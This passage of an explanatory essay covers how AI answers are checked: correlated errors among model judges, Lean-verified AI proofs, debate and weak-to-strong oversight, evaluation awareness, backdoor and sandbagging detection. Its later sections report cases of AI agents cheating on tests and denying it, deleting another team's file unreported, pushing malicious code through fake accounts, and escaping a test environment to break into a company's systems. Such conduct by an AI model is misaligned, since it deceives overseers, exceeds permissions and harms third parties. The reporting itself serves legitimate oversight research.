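Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they match on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. Across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

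Similarity also affected how models graded each other. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored higher than the smaller Qwen model, 51% to 41%.

Nikhil Garg, who worked on Kim's study, later co-wrote an objection, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026). Models' results may correlate because some questions are harder than others, just as two students who have never met may both fail the hard questions in an exam and pass the easy ones. The researchers reanalysed the kind of data behind both 2025 studies and found that allowing for each question's difficulty greatly reduced the apparent correlations, and sometimes reversed them. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the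 questions it affects look hard. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between those models almost disappeared, and it returned as they added more varied models.

For someone relying on agreement, why models make the same mistakes matters less than how often they do. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Another company's model may help if the mistakes come from one company's training data, but no model will help if the question lacks the information needed to answer it.

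Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, the same as in the shared-flaw example. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of models:

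effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

These nine models are worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers. Many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of the errors may be defensible, but even on the 179 clearest questions the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

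Newer models still seem to share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have been. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the test, since three accurate models will all disagree with a wrong reference answer. If about 5% of the reference answers were wrong, that alone could produce a correlation this high.

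Greater variety among models does not guarantee a better answer. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% without the weaker ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote often failed to pick it.

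Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and on another measure it rose slightly. They also tested for shared errors without using the answers, by giving both models two opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it does not show that the models are right.

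Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and every model got the same 17 wrong. That is 5.2% of the problems, compared with only about 2% predicted from the correlations between pairs. Chen explains the difference with the same shared-flaw formula, in which every model fails on some problems, however many models there are. For a problem that asks for the solution to an equation, substituting the answer back into the equation would be a better check than asking another model.

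## AI-written proofs that only a computer can check

Substituting a proposed solution into an equation tests the solution, whether a person or a machine found it. In 2026 a check of this kind settled the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches the space around each point. If it is never zero, the map keeps neighbouring points apart. The conjecture was that the map then keeps all points apart, so that anyone could work out the input from the output.

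Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, sets out a map found with Anthropic's AI model Fable. It turns (x, y, z) into (A, B, C), where:

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the conjecture is false. For the second input, C is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and A and B take only a little longer to compute. Finding the map was much harder. A, B and C have at most 120 adjustable coefficients each. The determinant of such a map can have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them had to be zero. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

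Most theorems have no such shortcut. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at complex numbers with real part ½. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. It has infinitely many zeros, so nobody could prove the hypothesis by calculating them all. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files of computer code, about 17 million lines, with no written version of the argument.

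### How a kernel checks a proof

The code is in Lean, a language for writing statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Every proof has to pass the kernel, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as the small trusted component around which Lean is built.

Suppose a proof has established that the square of every even number is even, and that 6 is even. The kernel accepts "the square of 6 is even" as the next step because it follows by a rule of logic. It rejects "the square of 7 is odd", which is true but does not follow from those two facts. How plausible a step looks and who wrote it make no difference, so mathematicians did not have to trust Alpöge or Claude, or read 17 million lines. Even if each line had only a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, a proof that long would contain about 17 errors.

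Some published proofs by people contain errors. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a flaw in a published argument for one important part, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and had to prove it another way. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself is true.

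Expert readers also take a long time to check a proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Readers using AI models found apparent problems in only about eight hours and told Vakil, who added a note to his post.

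### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as stated, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Take the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Suppose someone writes it in Lean like this:

For every natural number n, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than n, with (q − p)² ≤ 4.

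This is wrong in Lean, though it looks right on paper because only twin primes, apart from 2 and 3, are that close together. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero, and 101 − 113 is 0 instead of −12. The condition therefore holds whenever p is the larger prime. For n = 100, for example, p = 113 and q = 101 satisfy it. Because there are infinitely many primes, a short proof covers every n, and the kernel would correctly accept it even though it proves nothing about twin primes.

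Misstating a theorem is dangerous when the mistake makes it easier to prove. A mistake that makes the theorem false is harmless, because no valid proof of it exists. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Alpöge's main theorem uses a statement of the Riemann hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). The statement is short: for every complex number s, if zeta is zero at s and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

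The exception for 1 shows how easily such a statement could go wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function needs a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the first version lacked this exception until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed this out. If the value at 1 had been 0, that version would have been false. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well over a year before Alpöge's release, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The protein contest CASP protects its results in much the same way.

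The release also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. The statements about these functions came with the proof, so they had not received the same scrutiny beforehand. But all the statements together are only about twenty lines long, so experts can read them closely.

Other theorems need far more reading. Buzzard reports that the statement of Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. His reasoning holds for a definition that describes the wrong group, because the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would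 be false and no valid proof could exist. But a definition loose enough to admit extra groups could still pass.

Sometimes the Lean code proves a different result from the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to Buzzard's Xena post, 290 of them have Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Torres also describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow did not match the written proof. In such cases the theorem can be correct even if the written proof is wrong.

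### Extra axioms and faulty kernels

An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without proving it. Anyone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line, so reviewers use Lean to list every axiom a theorem depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these let a proof treat two statements that imply each other as equal, choose a member of any non-empty collection, and treat objects classed as equivalent as the same. Mathematicians routinely reason in these ways.

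The kernel is also software and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the supposed disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed an outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for handling the relevant definitions was ported from the kernel.

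Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, responded that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. He compared relying on one to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second checker helps, although these bugs were found in a deliberate search rather than in a proof that anyone had relied on.

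Lean's developers then added checkers that come with proofs of their own reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. This is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. The proof also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Even a correct program can misbehave if the software that compiles or runs it is faulty, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, Rust. The same fault is unlikely to let a false proof through both versions.

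### The checks on the Riemann proof

The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The official kernel and several other checkers, including con-leche and its Rust translation, accepted the proof. The checkers worked from an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

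Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the kernel accepted them again, and the checker nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. At MIT, Sutherland found that checking the proof took about 28 minutes with nanoda and just over three with con-leche. An older version of con-leche could not process the proof because it did not support one kind of definition, but a newer version accepted it.

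Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose AI had found the proof. The verdicts came from the kernels, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the runs. The shared dependency would be worrying if they had instead asked Claude whether the proof was correct.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that it proves the same five theorems and that all six kernels he tried accepted it. It rewrites Alpöge's argument, so it is not an independent proof, but it makes a hidden exploit less likely, since any trick in the original would have had to remain after the rewriting and be accepted by all six kernels. The two versions use different editions of Mathlib, and Artificial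 Wasteland quotes Sutherland as saying that nobody on his side had formally checked that the underlying definitions were equivalent.

### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but few if any could explain why. According to Torres, Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses, stated in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. Readers can follow the overall argument but must still rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

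Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof that people can read, and the least was Alpöge's, which existed only in Lean. A result that is easy to check can still be hard to understand. A student can confirm the Jacobian counterexample by hand, but Tao writes that in this form it looks like a "massive miracle". Others later explained it geometrically, and Tao wrote his post to work through that explanation with as few miracles as possible.

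The kernel's acceptance of a proof shows that a particular theorem is true. An explanation can also suggest which other problems the same idea will solve, or why a slightly different statement would fail. It also gives people another chance to notice a misstatement. Someone who knew that the false twin prime theorem depended only on choosing the larger prime first would see at once that something was wrong.

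### Why a scroll has no kernel

A kernel can check whether a theorem follows from its axioms because everything relevant is in the file. If two cells' contents total 10, Lean could prove that (5, 5) and (9, 1) both fit, but not which pair is in the cells, because that information isn't in the file. Similarly, someone could prove that an ink-detection program carries out its calculations correctly, but whether a mark in PHerc. 1667 is ink depends on what a scribe left on the papyrus.

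For proteins, a kernel could in principle check that a predicted shape has the lowest energy under a stated physical model, but a laboratory would still have to test whether the model describes the real protein. Programs such as PoseBusters already check whether structures follow simpler chemical rules, but a wrong structure can follow those too.

Most advice is even harder to check formally. Whether a patient should have an operation depends on facts about the patient's body and on what the patient values, and nobody has defined good advice precisely enough for a kernel to check. An AI system optimised for a flawed definition could satisfy it without giving good advice, just as 113 and 101 satisfy the false twin prime theorem, so researchers have been testing other ways for people to judge answers that they cannot formalise.

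## Experiments in judging AI answers beyond the judge's reach

To test whether people can judge answers beyond their own knowledge, researchers use questions that someone else can already answer. They withhold the correct answers and give the questions to a judge who could not answer them alone. The judge then uses an oversight method, such as questioning an AI model or listening to two models argue, and the researchers check whether it makes the judge's verdicts more accurate. This is a planted-signal test in which the signal is the known answer, and it tests the judge as much as the AI.

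Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. Researchers call it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the judge's and that of the experts who supply the answers.

These experiments must include some wrong answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer without evaluating it will also be right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often tell a model to argue for a wrong answer and measure the judge's false positive rate, defined here as the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

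Sandwiching has the same weakness as testing an ink detector on opened fragments. It uses questions that someone can answer, and these may differ from questions that no one can answer.

### How much of the gap a method closes

A judge's score depends on how hard the questions are, so it means little without something to compare it with. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR):

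PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

The weak score is what the overseer achieves alone. The ceiling is what the stronger system achieves when it learns from correct answers, and the result is what it achieves with the weak overseer's help. If these scores are 60, 80 and 72, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6.

A PGR of 0.6 may be less useful in practice than it sounds, because 28% of the answers in this example are still wrong and a user without the answer key would not know which. The measure is also unstable when the gap between the weak score and the ceiling is small. If the weak score is 78 and the ceiling is 80, a one-point error in the result changes the PGR by 0.5. Calculating the ceiling also requires the true answers, so PGR is useful in experiments but cannot measure how well oversight is working on a question nobody has solved.

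### Assistants, debates and weak teachers

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of the first sandwiching experiments. Participants answered exam questions from many specialist subjects and questions about long passages they had too little time to read. They could chat with a language model that they knew to be unreliable. On both tasks they scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone and much better than people without the model, but not as well as experts.

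The gain probably came from the model supplying facts and the people noticing when its explanations were incoherent. That is encouraging, but people may contribute less once a model is better than they are at both tasks.

In debate, two models argue for different answers before a judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. In early trials with arguments written by people, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that reading short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a passage they had not read in full.

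Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024 with language models as debaters. Judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters could read. Without help, human judges were right 60% of the time and model judges 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%. Debate therefore closed 70% of the gap to perfect accuracy for people and 54% for models. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges chose the right answer more often.

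The debaters in this study could quote the story, and software told the judge whether each quotation was genuine, so the judge had some evidence that neither debater could fake. Most of the judges could have answered the questions after reading the story, so they lacked information rather than ability. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated lack of information from lack of ability. Debate helped weak model judges when the debaters had a text that the judge had not seen. On tasks such as mathematics, where everyone had the same information, debate was sometimes no better than letting the judge answer alone.

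Burns and colleagues used a small, weak model in place of the human overseer. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The strong model was usually more accurate than its teacher. On a set of language tasks with the widest gap between teacher and student, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 0.25, where 0 means the student only matched its teacher and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. The median rose to nearly 0.8 when the researchers changed the training to favour the student's own confident answers over the teacher's.

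The method works because the strong model has already learned much from its earlier training, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task it should do. It copies mistakes with a consistent pattern more easily than scattered ones, which are hard to learn from, much as a stray false stroke can fade when an ink detector is retrained. The basic method also did much worse at predicting which of two replies people would prefer, a task closer to the training of real chatbots, where it recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

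Burns and colleagues also cautioned that the strong model's pretraining data probably included many correct, human-written answers to similar questions. The data would include no such examples for a subject where no person knows the answers.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Checking the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture took a few lines of arithmetic, though mathematicians had failed for decades to find one. People who are optimistic about oversight expect many other answers to be easier to check than to find. For example, a reader can notice a contradiction in an argument they could not have written, and a patient can tell whether a treatment worked without knowing how to develop it.

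Debate could extend this advantage. Suppose a model claims to know the total of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to add them up. The model must state the total of each half, and the judge checks with one short sum that the two figures add up to the overall total. If they do, but the overall total is wrong, the figure for at least one half must be wrong too. The model's opponent picks a half with a wrong figure, and the model splits that half again. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

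Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed AI debate in 2018, made a mathematical version of this argument. They showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle a class of problems thought to be far harder than those whose answers the judge could check directly.

The argument fails if the opponent cannot find the faulty half. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that debaters in their experiments could build long arguments with a flaw that neither side could locate, so an honest opponent could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be right. The chance that all of them are right is about 37%, yet a judge who checks any one step will almost certainly find no error. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that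 avoids this problem in theory, provided the conclusion does not depend on very small differences in the probabilities of the steps.

One confirmed mistake can be enough to reject an answer, but a judge who finds no mistakes may have overlooked one, just as a radiologist may see nothing odd in an image that is missing a lesion. Confirming that a long program has no serious flaw can be harder than writing a similar program.

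Training can make the judge's task harder still. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied models trained with human feedback, a standard method that rewards answers people approve of. They gave people a few minutes to assess each answer, then compared the verdicts with the truth. The training led people to approve of more answers but did not make the models better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and by 18 points on programming problems. After training, the models defended wrong answers more convincingly and wrote faulty programs that were harder to check.

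This is the strongest evidence against assuming that judging stays easy. The time limit was short and the people had no AI help, so it does not show that judging is harder than producing in general. But a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers may not reliably predict their accuracy once a model has been rewarded for winning their approval.

### Results since 2025

Some of the best recent results came from methods that use no outside judge. In 2025, Wen and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, had a model label a set of questions itself. Their program searched for labels that the model could predict from one another and that did not contradict each other. On three tests, including one on common misconceptions and one on checking solutions to math problems, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones.

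The labels are pseudo-labels, so a consistent mistake could survive the search. The method also depends on the model already having the relevant concept. When the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance. This is expected, because nothing in the poems makes that preference more coherent than any other. The failure matters for oversight because what people want from an AI system may be just as hard to infer from consistency alone.

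Debate has also helped people who had strong opinions. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change after hearing either one AI adviser or two that disagreed. Debate improved accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points compared with a single adviser. People who began with mistaken views also moved towards the truth, though by less.

Other work suggests that oversight will weaken as the gap in ability widens. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) had models oversee one another in four games and gave each side a chess-style rating. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher, a lead that would give a chess player about 91% of the points. Even with the best chain of intermediate overseers, the estimate was about 52% for debate and no more than 14% for the other three games. The games were simple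 and the chains theoretical, so the exact percentages matter less than the large difference between tasks.

In 2026 Anthropic applied the known-answer design to research, where a result can take months to check. It had nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels, the problem Burns and colleagues had studied. A server held the correct answers and returned the PGR of each method the copies tried. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in a week with existing methods. The copies reached 0.97 after five more days.

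Two further tests weakened this result. On new datasets, the best method scored 0.94 for mathematics but 0.47 for programming. These scores are fairer estimates than the 0.97, which came from scoring many attempts against the same answers. Anthropic also tried the method on a larger model, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement.

Some of the copies also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, and had the strong model choose it without using the weak teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to be assessing to see which ones worked. Anthropic's staff recognised these shortcuts because they understood the task well. The server could also score each attempt quickly, which is rare in research. Nobody can build a server to score whether a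 safety method will still work on a model that does not yet exist.

### When the model can recognise the test

An AI model can recognise a test and behave differently because of it, whereas a papyrus is unaffected by tests of the method used to read it. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model could use this ability to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging, or to appear safer than it is. LIGO could hide planted signals from its scientists partly because they had agreed not to look for them. Evaluators have no such agreement with a model, which may be able to recognise a test from the wording of the task alone.

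The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that examines new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties people rely on to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

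That figure counts the runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was in a test, not those in which it concluded that it was or changed its behaviour. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model had made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models.

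Even this figure does not show whether the choices would have been worse without awareness of being tested, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of that. One way to find out is to suppress the internal signals associated with being in a test and repeat the same tasks. When Anthropic did this in 2025 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased in some tests.

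During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models knew they were being evaluated. The test score can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same score even though they predict different behaviour outside the test.

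More realistic tests would help to decide between them. AISI has built a tool that imitates the setting where a model would normally work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used such a setting and found that one Claude model mentioned the possibility of a test less often than another, but both could distinguish tests from real use when asked directly. The fact that a model doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

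### Learning to satisfy the grader

A model can also exploit a test without trying to appear safe. If training rewards a high score, the model may learn to get one through a shortcut, which developers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents do this on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, the company averages the percentage of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The averages range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

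Cheating includes tampering with the task's scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be due to the choice of scenarios, but the lowest figures are less precise than they look. An agent that cheated in 20% of its runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. The percentages also do not measure how often the agents cheat in everyday use, which depends on how often everyday tasks offer a similar shortcut. An agent that recognised the scenarios as tests might cheat less in them than elsewhere.

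Gray Swan could count the cheating because its researchers had written the scenarios and knew which shortcuts to look for. A reviewer who reads only an agent's final report might see that the space was free and approve the work. Asking the agent is also unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

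Experimenters have to keep the answers from the model as well as from the judge. In the same month, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) recounts the incident and describes research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. A grader that is easy to fool can therefore lead to worse behavior as well as wrong scores.

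### Evidence from inside the model

A model's internal activity, the numbers its network calculates on the way to each word, might provide a physical check on its answers, because it is a separate record from the words. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) sets out the usual argument that a deceptive model could write whatever its overseers wanted to read, but that faking the process that produced the text would be much harder. Nanda doubts that this is enough, because the tools for reading internal activity make mistakes and there is usually no ground truth to test them against.

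Researchers can create a ground truth by planting a behaviour in a model. In 2024 Anthropic tested detectors on models it had trained to misbehave after a certain trigger, for instance by writing insecure code if the prompt gave a particular year. The researchers fitted each detector to one labelled set of texts and tested it on another. Given one normal case and one in which the model was about to misbehave, the best detectors ranked the second as more suspicious over 99% of the time. But a behaviour trained into a model on purpose may leave a clearer trace than one that develops by itself.

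A harder test was much less encouraging. In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game that evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team could not reliably tell which ones did. Methods based only on the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Detectors of internal activity were more promising but also made mistakes. Further training on correct examples was the most effective way to restore hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it could raise false alarms.

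Newer tools describe a language model's internal activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one that uses two language models trained together. The first turns a pattern of activity into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. If the rebuilt pattern is close to the original, the description must contain information about the original.

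This resembles checking a reconstruction by calculating the measurement it would produce, and it has a similar weakness. The two models could match well using a private code, or words that do not mean what a human reader takes them to mean. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out that the training objective does not require plain English, and that the models mostly use it because of how their training begins. The description also comes from a language model, so it tends to be fluent even where it is wrong.

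A perturbation test offers better evidence. The researchers gave a model the first line of a rhyming couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, and generated a description of its internal activity before it began the second line. The description included a plan to end that line with "rabbit". To test whether the plan affected the output, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. If the description had been only a plausible story, there would be no reason to expect the model's rhyme to change to match the edit. The test is convincing for a rhyme because one word shows whether the edit worked. It is harder to devise an equally clear test of whether a model privately doubts its own research findings.

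Choosing the clearest readings can also mislead. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a different tool partly by discarding groups of activity that gave poor readings and filtering out spurious words. In their evaluations, the new version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Those evaluations matter because, without them, a filter could simply remove the readings people found surprising.

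Developers have a growing need for such tools because models can now do more without writing down their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2 and gives it as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts practical monitoring ahead of a full account of how networks work. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

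Even a perfectly accurate reading of a model's internal activity would show only what the model had computed, including whether it was concealing something. If the model mistook a papyrus fibre for ink, its internal activity would contain the same error as its answer.
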